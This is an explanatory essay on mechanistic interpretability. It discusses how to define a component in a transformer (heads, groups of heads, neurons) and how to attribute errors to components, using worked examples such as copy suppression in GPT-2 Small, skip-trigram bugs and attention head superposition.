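# Defining a localised component in a neural network for mechanistic interpretability

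## Transformers, their parts and four kinds of error

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers divide a trained model into parts and try to work out what each part does. A component is any part that an analyst treats as a single unit, with its own inputs, outputs and effect. Some candidates, such as layers and attention heads, are part of the network's design. Researchers construct others by fitting a second model to the first. The field has not agreed on which parts to use, and the choice determines what an analyst can find and which part they blame when the network makes an error.

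*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes how GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes the prompt "All's fair in love and". Components in the earlier layers predict that the next word will repeat one already in the text, namely "love". A later attention head, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), responds to that prediction by attending back to the earlier "love" and lowering its score, which leaves more probability for "war". Suppose, for simplicity, that a single earlier head does all the copying and adds 2 points to the score of "love", and that L10H7 takes the same 2 points away. An analyst who studies the copying head alone would correctly find that it pushes towards a wrong word, while one who treats the two heads as a single component would, also correctly, find a net contribution of zero and nothing to correct.

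The same head can also appear to be the one in error. Researchers studying narrow tasks had already found that heads of L10H7's type consistently lower the score of the right answer. In one such task, the model reads about John and Mary going to the store, reaches "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", and should continue with "John". The copying heads are right here, but L10H7 still lowers the score of "John". However, McDougall and colleagues found that this suppression improves the model's predictions over ordinary text. Whether a head seems to be making an error therefore depends on the texts an analyst tests it with, as well as on where the analyst draws its boundary.

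### How a transformer computes

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The division can be odd: in the models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, examined, "Ralph" with a space before it is one token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block (a feed-forward network), and each part adds its output to the vector it received. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the vectors after layer $\ell$ are

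$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

By this rule, the final vector equals the original token vector plus the output of every block. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. It does no processing itself. Blocks read from it and add to it, and whatever one block adds stays unless a later block subtracts it.

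Attention blocks move information between token positions, and each block contains several heads that work in parallel. A head compares the current position with itself and every earlier position, and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It uses these weights to average transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, which gives a short vector $r$, often 64 or 128 numbers long. An output matrix then maps $r$ back to the full width of the residual stream. One matrix product, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and another, the OV circuit, determines what it writes when it attends there.

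The usual presentation of attention hides the fact that heads are separable. It stacks the short vectors of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut $W_O$ into blocks, one per head, and observed that

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \left[\, W_O^{1},\; W_O^{2},\; \dots \right] \begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ r^{2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_i W_O^{i}\, r^{i}.$$

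Each block of the matrix multiplies only its own head's vector. A layer's attention output is therefore the sum of its heads' outputs, and it would be the same if each head ran alone and added its own contribution. This is the mathematical justification for treating a head as a component, but it is weak because the terms of a sum can be grouped in any way. The algebra supports treating the pair of heads in the "love" example as a component as well as it supports treating either head alone as one. The heads are also independent only within a layer, because a head in a later layer reads a residual stream that earlier heads have added to.

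An MLP block acts on each token position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the block's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions. The block's output is again a sum, in which each neuron contributes a fixed vector, a column of $W_2$, scaled by the neuron's activation. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, individual neurons have a special status in the computation that individual coordinates of the residual stream lack. If the whole stream were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the model's behaviour would not change.

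At the top of the stack the model takes the inner product of the final vector with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. The results are the logits, the "scores" of the opening example, and a further step converts them into probabilities. Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the fixed vectors for two candidate tokens and $o_c$ the output of component $c$. The lead of $a$ over $b$ is then

$$(u_a - u_b)\cdot h_{\text{final}} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h_0 + \sum_c (u_a - u_b)\cdot o_c .$$

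Each term is one component's direct contribution to the choice between $a$ and $b$, and researchers call the calculation direct logit attribution. Transformers rescale their vectors at several points (layer normalisation), and the formula makes one simplification by treating this rescaling as fixed for a given input. Analysts prefer logits to probabilities here because a component's effect on a probability depends on what the rest of the network has contributed. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

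Some of these parts differ in recent models. In Llama 3, for instance, several heads share one set of keys and values (the quantities used in the comparison and the average), so even the boundary of a head is less clear than in GPT-2.

### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons communicate through it. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks get around this limit by storing more features than they have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this word names a city".

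A plane, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When the first feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of zero. This interference does little harm when few features are present at once, and in spaces with many dimensions the directions can be much closer to perpendicular. But neither axis of the plane corresponds to a single feature, so a neuron on either axis responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

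Polysemantic neurons are common, but it is less certain that superposition explains them. Barez and colleagues list that explanation among the field's unproven hypotheses, citing work in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. The same kind of sharing may occur across heads and across layers. If it does, even a perfect description of one head would cover only part of an operation.

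### Ablation, patching and circuits

Direct logit attribution shows what a component adds directly to the output. It leaves out the component's effects through later components, so researchers intervene on the model. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zeros, an average or another uninformative value, then run the model and see what changes. The choice of value can alter the result.

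Activation patching replaces the output with something more specific: the activation that the same component had on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should continue with "Rome". The analyst runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves the output of one MLP block, runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output in place of the original, and checks how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every block gives a map of where the landmark matters. The second prompt controls what the map shows. If the analyst replaces the Louvre with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the experiment locates the parts that handle language instead. Barez and colleagues write the effect of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ as

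$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is a measure such as a logit difference, and $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement. With zeros or averages for $\tilde h_S$, the same formula covers ablation.

Patching can run in two directions. Noising puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run and shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts normal activations into a corrupted run and shows which parts are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda invent a tiny network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising the neuron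 alone restores "Prize", but denoising the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. An analyst who used only denoising would therefore miss the head.

The reverse happens when either of two components can do the job alone. Noising one changes nothing because the other suffices, while denoising finds both. In real models, some heads take up a task only when an analyst disables the head that normally performs it. This is a form of self-repair, and it means that an important component can look dispensable under ablation.

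The head and the neuron in the Nobel example form a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out a given task. (The word has a different meaning in the QK and OV "circuits" inside a head.) Ideally, a circuit is small, necessary for the behaviour and sufficient for it. Barez and colleagues observe that circuits rarely meet all three criteria, and that a typical one explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

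### What people ask of a component

Analysts want four things from a component. It should have a clear boundary, so that two people can agree on what is inside it. It should have a function they can describe and an effect they can test by experiment. It should also be useful for editing the model's behaviour or monitoring it for signs of trouble.

A component can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. A head in GPT-2 has an exact boundary whether or not anyone can describe its function. An ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. It proposes stating the operation in advance and deriving predictions about which later quantities should change, in which direction, and which should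 stay the same. Even a correctly located mechanism may not be useful for controlling the behaviour.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the most systematic comparison of possible units, which it sorts by three properties.

Granularity is the most familiar of these. A model has few layers, more heads and far more neurons. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so an analyst can quickly ablate all 144 heads one by one. But the number of possible sets of neurons doubles with every neuron added, so testing every set is infeasible. Finer units tend to isolate one phenomenon better than coarser units do, but they tend to cover fewer cases.

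Units also differ in whether they are causal bottlenecks, points through which all the information must pass. The residual stream after a given layer is a bottleneck. If an analyst replaces it, at every token position, with its value from another input, the model gives exactly the output it would have given for that other input. Because this result is guaranteed, it reveals very little about how the model reached its answer. A head is not a bottleneck, because the residual stream carries information around it, so a large effect from patching a single head is more informative.

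Finally, a unit may be native to the network or learned. Layers, heads and neurons are native. A direction in activation space that mixes many neurons is learned, because the mixing weights are not in the original network and the analyst has to find them by fitting a second model or running an optimisation. Learned units are often easier to interpret, but the fitting procedure can introduce structure that the network does not have.

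Mueller and colleagues judge a chosen unit by its sparsity (it uses little of the network), generality (it explains a wide range of data), selectivity (it explains little besides the phenomenon of interest) and faithfulness (it stays true to the original model). Researchers who want to explain a behaviour also need a unit that people can understand. This matters much less if they only want to edit the model, and a whole layer may then be good enough. On this account, the best component depends on the goal, so researchers who disagree about whether to use heads or layers may have different goals.

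Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural parts. Neurons and heads respond to unrelated things. Experiments that edit single layers suggest that a layer is too coarse a unit, and some representations appear to stretch over several layers. This is good evidence that the architectural parts are not the network's natural units, but it does not show that some other set of units is. Sharkey and colleagues openly acknowledge the defects of the leading learned alternative.

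According to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), an analysis will fail if it makes wrong assumptions about a network's basic units. For example, studying single neurons will not help if the network stores its information in directions that span many neurons. This seems too strong as a general rule. Hu and colleagues advise treating the unit as a hypothesis and testing it against evidence from neighbouring levels, and the history of L10H7 fits their advice better. Earlier researchers chose a usable unit, the head, but misjudged it because they tested it on too narrow a range of text. Testing the same unit on a wider range corrected the mistake.

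*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) documents that "feature" may mean a single neuron, a direction or a node in a circuit, and attributes this ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Two researchers who report "the feature responsible" for an error may therefore mean different kinds of object.

### Four kinds of error

The word "error" is no better behaved. Four meanings need separate names, and the ones here are working terms, not standard vocabulary.

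- A model mistake is an output of the network that is wrong by a stated standard. Example: GPT-2 Small continues "All's fair in love and" with "love".
- A unit-level mistake is a contribution by one component towards a wrong output, whether or not the final output is wrong. Example: a head raises the logit of "love", and the model still answers "war".
- Residual error is the behaviour left unexplained when an analyst describes the network in the chosen units. Example: copy suppression accounts for 76.9 per cent of L10H7's effect on GPT-2 Small's output, and the other 23.1 per cent is residual error. (The residual stream has nothing to do with it.)
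- False localisation is an analyst's conclusion that credits a component with an effect that arises elsewhere. Example: having seen the neuron alone restore "Prize", an analyst concludes that the neuron also fetches the word "Nobel", which is the head's work.

Model mistakes and unit-level mistakes happen in the network, while residual error and false localisation are faults in an account of the network. An account of a model that never gave a wrong answer could still contain plenty of both faults.

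Model mistakes depend on the stated standard, since "love" is a poor guess at the proverb but a grammatical English word. They don't depend on how the network is divided, whereas unit-level mistakes depend on it heavily. If the wrong token leads, the terms that make up its lead have a positive sum, so at least one of them must be positive. Every model mistake therefore involves some contribution in the wrong direction, but no single contribution has to be large, and regrouping the terms can make a particular wrong contribution disappear, as it did with the pair of heads. Some unit-level mistakes are also not worth removing. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", and must then also raise that of "keep … at mind". This is a bug, but the head probably still helps the model overall.

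The two faults of description need different checks. One checks for residual error by measuring how much of the behaviour the account recovers, which Barez and colleagues call completeness. One checks for false localisation by comparing the importance a method assigns to a component with the effect of intervening on it.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of language models that write the wrong sign in mathematical work, shows why the second check matters. In Qwen-2.5-72B, direct logit attribution ranked H44 in layer 77 as the attention head pushing most strongly towards the wrong sign, with an average contribution of 0.36 logits, which is a unit-level mistake. On 147 fresh errors in computing determinants, the wrong sign led by 5.19 logits on average. Ablating H44 at the position of the sign cut that lead by 0.17 logits, about 3 per cent, and corrected none of the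 answers. Naming H44 as the source of the errors would therefore be false localisation, even though it does push towards the wrong sign.

Sometimes a single head does cause the error. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026), which studies problems that take many steps of reasoning, reports that removing certain heads individually turned wrong predictions into right ones on two tasks and left correct predictions intact. That study selected heads by the effect of removing them, whereas H44 ranked first by direct contribution, and ablation did not confirm that ranking.

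## A single attention head as the component

Attention heads are an obvious place to start looking for components if removing one can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The architecture also seems to make them suitable, because each head has its own attention pattern (the full table of its attention weights) and adds its own term to the layer's sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that the vectors inside a head typically have between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the residual stream, so two heads can easily read from and write to parts of it that don't overlap.

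### From four matrices to two circuits

A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream vector at position $j$. With $A_{ij}$ for the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $v_j$ for the transformed copy of $x_j$ (its "value"), the head computes its output $o_i$ in three steps:

$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O r_i .$$

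Substituting each step into the next gives

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j .$$

The attention weights mix positions, and the matrix $W_O W_V$ transforms the vector from each position. $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only as this product, which is called the OV circuit.

The other two matrices produce the attention weights. The head forms a "query" $W_Q x_i$ at the current position and a "key" $W_K x_j$ at each position it could attend to. Their inner product is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Leaving out a constant scaling factor,

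$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}} .$$

Similarly, the attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which is the QK circuit. Applying the same rotation to all the queries and keys would change both matrices but leave every score the same, so there is little point in interpreting either matrix alone.

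In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP block, an analyst can restate both circuits in terms of words. Each $x_j$ is then just the vector for the token at position $j$, setting aside the information about position. Let $W_E$ be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ the matrix that turns final vectors into logits. The two circuits become two tables:

$$\text{QK table: } W_E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K W_E, \qquad \text{OV table: } W_U W_O W_V W_E .$$

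Each table has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. In the first, the entry for "in" and "keep" is the score with which "in" attends back to "keep". In the second, the entry for "mind" and "keep" is the amount that full attention to "keep" would add to the logit of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call a triple such as "keep … in" followed by "mind" a skip-trigram. They also found "Israel … K" followed by "nes", where "K" and "nes" form the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

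With about 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, each table has some 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues also looked for ways to summarise the tables. One summary uses the eigenvalues of the OV table to test whether a head mostly copies, meaning that it raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model appeared to mostly copy, but Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that a table can pass and still lower the logits of some tokens the head attends to.

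A head is harder to interpret in isolation in deeper models, because $x_j$ then includes the output of earlier heads. An induction head, for example, continues a repeated sequence. If the text contains "A B" and then "A" again, the head attends to "B" and predicts it. It can find "B" only because an earlier head has copied information about the preceding token into B's position.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026), which introduces a tool for inspecting heads, describes a stranger case from Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with an attention weight of 0.87. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell to 0.08. Neither the text alone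 nor the later head's parameters alone would have explained why it attended to "a".

### Skip-trigram bugs

Even in a one-layer model, the split into two tables limits what a head can do. Fix the source word as "keep". Let $\alpha_b$ be the attention weight from a later word $b$ back to "keep", and $\beta_c$ the OV entry for the next word $c$. The head's effect on the logit of $c$ is then

$$E_{bc} = \alpha_b\,\beta_c .$$

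If $b$ is "in" or "at" and $c$ is "mind" or "bay", these effects form a two-by-two table of rank one, meaning that each row is a multiple of the other. Attention weights are positive, so a head that raises "keep … in mind" must have a positive $\beta_{\text{mind}}$, and one that raises "keep … at bay" must have a positive $\beta_{\text{bay}}$. A head that raises both therefore also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". With weights of 0.5 from each preposition and writes of 4 to each noun, all four phrases gain 2. The head cannot encode that "in" goes with "mind", because the attention factor does not depend on the next word and the output factor does not depend on the preposition.

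Elhage and colleagues often found such bugs in the heads of their one-layer models. They did not determine how much the bugs worsen the models' predictions, or whether larger models also have them.

### Two heads that cancel

A second head can remove the limit. Suppose head 1 attends to "keep" with weight 0.6 from "in" and 0.2 from "at", and full attention to "keep" would add 3.75 to "mind" and −1.25 to "bay". Head 2 attends to "keep" with weight 0.2 from "in" and 0.6 from "at", and its full attention would add −1.25 to "mind" and 3.75 to "bay". The rest of each head's attention goes to words that have no effect on "mind" or "bay".

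| Phrase | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in mind | 0.6 × 3.75 = 2.25 | 0.2 × −1.25 = −0.25 | 2 |
| keep … in bay | 0.6 × −1.25 = −0.75 | 0.2 × 3.75 = 0.75 | 0 |
| keep … at mind | 0.2 × 3.75 = 0.75 | 0.6 × −1.25 = −0.75 | 0 |
| keep … at bay | 0.2 × −1.25 = −0.25 | 0.6 × 3.75 = 2.25 | 2 |

An analyst who takes heads as components will count four unit-level mistakes here. Head 1 raises "at mind" by 0.75 and lowers the correct "at bay" by 0.25, and head 2 makes the corresponding errors with "in". An analyst who takes the pair as the component will find none, since the pair adds exactly 2 to each right phrase and nothing to either wrong one. (Ablating one head would expose the errors of the other.)

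The pair's total effect also doesn't show whether either head makes mistakes. A different pair could have the same total effect with neither head pushing towards a wrong phrase. In that pair, one head attends to "keep" only from "in", with weight 0.5, and writes 4 to "mind" alone, while the other does the same for "at" and "bay". Whether each head makes mistakes depends on how training happened to divide the computation between them.

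*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studied transformers trained on sequences whose correct predictions the researchers could derive, and found that the task constrained only the heads' combined contribution. Some heads specialised, while others took part in several computations at once. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a two-head model in which the second head cancels the first head's output when that output would be wrong.

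### Competition for attention

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a more basic objection to Elhage and colleagues' claim that one can read a one-layer model's skip-trigrams from its weights without running it. He argued that this is mathematically false because a head's attention weights must sum to one. The more a head attends to one word, the less it attends to the others, so the 0.6 in the table depends on the rest of the text as well as on "in" and "keep".

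Shlegeris's example is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model is given the first three characters and must predict the fourth. No skip-trigram helps, because knowing any single earlier character leaves T and F equally likely. Two heads in one layer can still solve the task, because on each string one head writes the correct answer and the other writes nothing. From Q, the first head attends almost entirely to B if B is present, and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to C or D, and writes T for C and F for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B, except that it writes F for C and T for D.

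B turns the first head off, but its column in that head's OV table is empty, so it looks irrelevant to the head's output. Shlegeris suggested that in a real model, a head that proposes related nouns in news articles could attend strongly to programming keywords whenever the text is code, and write nothing there. An analyst reading the head's tables would list many skip-trigrams that make no sense in code and might call them bugs, although the head never acts on them in code.

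Competition for attention can also spoil the cancellation between the two "keep" heads. If a word added to the text takes half of head 1's attention from "in", the weight on "keep" falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Even if the new word writes nothing relevant and has no effect on head 2, the pair now adds 0.875 to "mind" and 0.375 to "bay", so the pair makes a mistake too. Treating the two heads as one component removed their errors only for the texts behind the original numbers.

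The rank-one argument holds despite this objection. Attention to "keep" scales the head's effects on "mind" and "bay" by the same factor, so competition for attention can weaken both effects but can't change the ratio between them. The objection does undermine attempts to read off how large a bug is, or whether it ever occurs.

Chris Olah, who drafted the Elhage paper, replied that the behaviour is best understood as competition between skip-trigrams. Proteins compete in a similar way, in that one with a higher binding affinity can block one with a lower affinity. Predicting what happens in a cell requires accounting for this blocking, but the affinities are still real. Olah also said that the paper had described the heads as independent of one another, but had not meant that the skip-trigrams within a head were. A footnote did mention that attention depends on all the earlier tokens, though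 Olah admitted not having realised that competition could produce behaviour like that in the four-string example.

Both seem right about different things. A table entry describes a real tendency of the head, but turning that tendency into a prediction requires the rest of the text. It is still unclear how often this matters in practice. An early attempt to measure the fit found that skip-trigrams, together with simple word-pair statistics, described a one-layer model only moderately well. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still did not know how often heads implement rules such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", because they had studied one pair of positions at a time, which hides any competition between tokens.

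### What makes an entry a bug

Shlegeris concluded more generally from the example that researchers should not expect to understand a model without reference to the texts it processes. Olah partly agreed. A complete account of the mechanism, like a list of binding affinities, covers every possible input. An account tied to a particular set of texts, like a list of which proteins block which in practice, is simpler and shows what matters for those texts, but it may fail on others. Olah preferred the complete account because the main worry in safety is how models behave on inputs unlike their training data.

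Olah conceded, however, that the mechanism isn't enough to identify bugs. The head implements both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at mind" as skip-trigrams, and an impartial description lists both without marking either as wrong. The researchers used their knowledge of English to judge that the first is correct and the second is a bug. Such a judgement needs a reference, which may be the training text or some outside task.

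Later work used the reference texts to measure whether a connection helps the model. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) defines interference weights as real connections in a model that make its predictions worse, or at least no better. A connection meets this definition if removing it does not raise the model's average prediction error (its loss) on the reference texts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applies this test to a one-layer transformer with four heads. The model can finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". On the direct path from "IN" to the output, which bypasses the heads, the strongest connection favours "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so any effect the connection has makes the prediction worse. Because other paths outweigh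 it, its effect is only about a thousandth as large as that of the most influential connections from "IN".

This definition of a bug is clear, but it doesn't apply neatly to the "keep" head. The wrong effect on "at mind" is the product of two quantities, the attention from "at" to "keep" and the write from "keep" to "mind". The head needs the first for "at bay" and the second for "in mind". A test that removed each in turn could show that both help on average, and so detect no bug.

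The choice of reference also matters for safety. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. If so, a connection that is harmless on ordinary text could matter a great deal on text written by an attacker. They think it likely that alignment research can mostly ignore interference weights, but are not fully convinced.

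### Heads with several functions

Many attention heads perform several functions, unlike the heads discussed so far. A head that appears to perform one function incorrectly may be performing another well.

Head 1.4 of a small four-layer, attention-only model behaves in at least three ways. In some places it attends to the last few tokens, in others it acts as an induction head, and in code it attends from the start of one line to an earlier line with deeper indentation. All three behaviours affect the model's predictions. On 120 prompts that called for induction, the model's top prediction was correct 93 per cent of the time, but only 25 per cent when researchers redirected the head's attention at the decisive position to the start-of-text token. Accuracy fell from 100 to 4 per cent on 50 prompts that depended on indentation, and from 100 to 80 per cent on 50 that depended on recent tokens.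 The prompts were built to bring out each behaviour, so these figures don't indicate how often each occurs in ordinary text. Silencing the head at every position to fix a bad prediction about indentation would also remove much of the model's induction on prompts like these.

Luger and colleagues found a similar head in Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that it helps the model track line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. In ordinary text, it also joins words that the tokeniser has split, attending from "ability" back to "interpret", and joins the two parts of a year, attending from "776" back to "1". Its queries, keys and outputs each fell into three separate clusters, one per behaviour. When the researchers varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit their earlier analysis had not suggested.

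In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 90 per cent of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features, on each attention layer. For each of the 144 heads, they then read through the ten features most closely tied to it. The estimate depends on people judging which features are unrelated, and the features can be very narrow. In the models they studied, the researchers found hundreds of features that each predict one particular token by induction, including one just for "board". A single broad function can therefore appear as many features, and the estimate depends on whether the reader recognises that they belong together.

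Olah had made the related point, in the exchange with Shlegeris, that a unit can be mislabelled and still do only one thing. Researchers might label a unit in an image model a golden retriever detector, then find that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds. Luger and colleagues describe a head that may be like this. Earlier work had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, yet none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and copy it. Their best guess is that this is one general function, though they had checked only a handful of examples.

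Olah thought that most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, and that heads which attend to the previous token are even closer to having a single role. The evidence was informal and came from looking at the heads' behaviour on many random pieces of text. This is compatible with the count from GPT-2 Small, because a head whose behaviour is nearly all induction would still count as having several roles if it also did a little of something else. Olah argued that having one primary role is good enough, since the minor roles interfere only mildly with an analysis of the major one.

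An analyst can mistake a head's minor role for its main one. Early in Anthropic's history, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic, using only arithmetic expressions as inputs, and soon had a partial explanation. The explanation failed on the full range of training text, where the components involved were often mainly doing other things. Likewise, when an analyst traces an error on a narrow task to a head, the error may come from something the head does only rarely.

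A head with several roles can write the output of each in a different direction of the residual stream, which would let an analyst separate the roles using a smaller unit than the head. It is harder to establish that one operation is spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that learned attention features worked markedly worse when each had to use a single head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a layer's query and key matrices into pieces and reports that most of them have some weight in every head.

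## Groups of heads as the component

If training spreads one operation over several heads, the natural component is the group of heads that carries it out. According to the attention head superposition hypothesis, a model can hold more attention operations than it has heads, because each operation uses several heads and each head takes part in several operations. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan proposed the hypothesis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes.

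### Toy models of superposition

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. These skip-trigrams conflicted because they all began with the same token but needed different outputs. For example, "0 … 1" was followed by 4 and "0 … 2" by 5, just as "keep … in" can be followed by "mind" and "keep … at" by "bay". When there were more skip-trigrams of this kind than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads.

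Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out how a simpler model with two heads solves the task. The first head attends to the current token and raises the logit of the token that would complete the skip-trigram, so it raises the logit of 4 after every 1. If the text contains a 0, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the second head attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added. Together, the two heads raise the logit of 4 only when both 0 and 1 are present.

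Two heads can handle a large number of skip-trigrams perfectly this way. Features in superposition normally interfere with one another, but these don't, so the three researchers were no longer certain that "superposition" was the best description. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* called the episode a cautionary tale. An algorithm that doesn't line up with single heads may be neither approximate nor overcrowded, and the analyst may just not understand it yet. The commenter seems right about the word, but the point matters less for the choice of component. Taken alone, the head that raises 4 after every 1 makes a mistake whenever 0 is absent, while the pair makes none, whether or not the arrangement is called superposition.

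A toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) does produce interference. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly started with five "true" heads, each with its own attention pattern $A^f$ and OV matrix $W^f$, and trained a model to imitate their combined effect with only two. Each of the two heads uses a weighted mixture of the five patterns and the same mixture of the five OV matrices. Let $m_f$ be the pair of weights that operation $f$ has in the two heads. Multiplying out the mixtures gives the two heads' total output at position $i$:

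$$\sum_{f}\sum_{g}\,(m_f\cdot m_g)\sum_j A^f_{ij}\,W^g x_j .$$

The terms with $f = g$ are the five intended operations. Every other term pairs one operation's attention pattern with another's output. These unwanted terms would vanish if the vectors $m_f$ were all perpendicular to each other, but this is impossible for five vectors in a plane. If the vectors have length 1 and are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, each intended operation has a coefficient of 1, and the unwanted terms have coefficients of 0.31 or −0.81.

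The trained model arranged its five operations in a pattern much like the one that features form in superposition. This tended to happen only when the OV matrices were sparse (mostly zeros), probably because a mismatched write then affects few entries of the output. The model was also unrealistic in that it received the attention patterns ready-made and could mix them with any weights, while a real head has to compute its own pattern from queries and keys.

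### Three tasks in two heads

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) gives an example that shows more directly how superposition would affect an analysis of errors. Heads X and Y must produce the answer A, B or C, depending on the context. X is active in contexts A and B, where it adds 1 to A's logit, adds 2 to B's and subtracts 2 from C's. Y is active in contexts A and C, where it adds 1 to A's logit, adds 2 to C's and subtracts 2 from B's.

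| Context | Active heads | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | −2 + 2 = 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

In context A, X alone would give B and Y alone would give C, but together they give A with a lead of 2. An analyst who treats the pair as the component finds no mistake there. Grouping doesn't remove every mistake, because in context B the pair still wrongly adds 1 to the logit of A, though not enough to change the answer.

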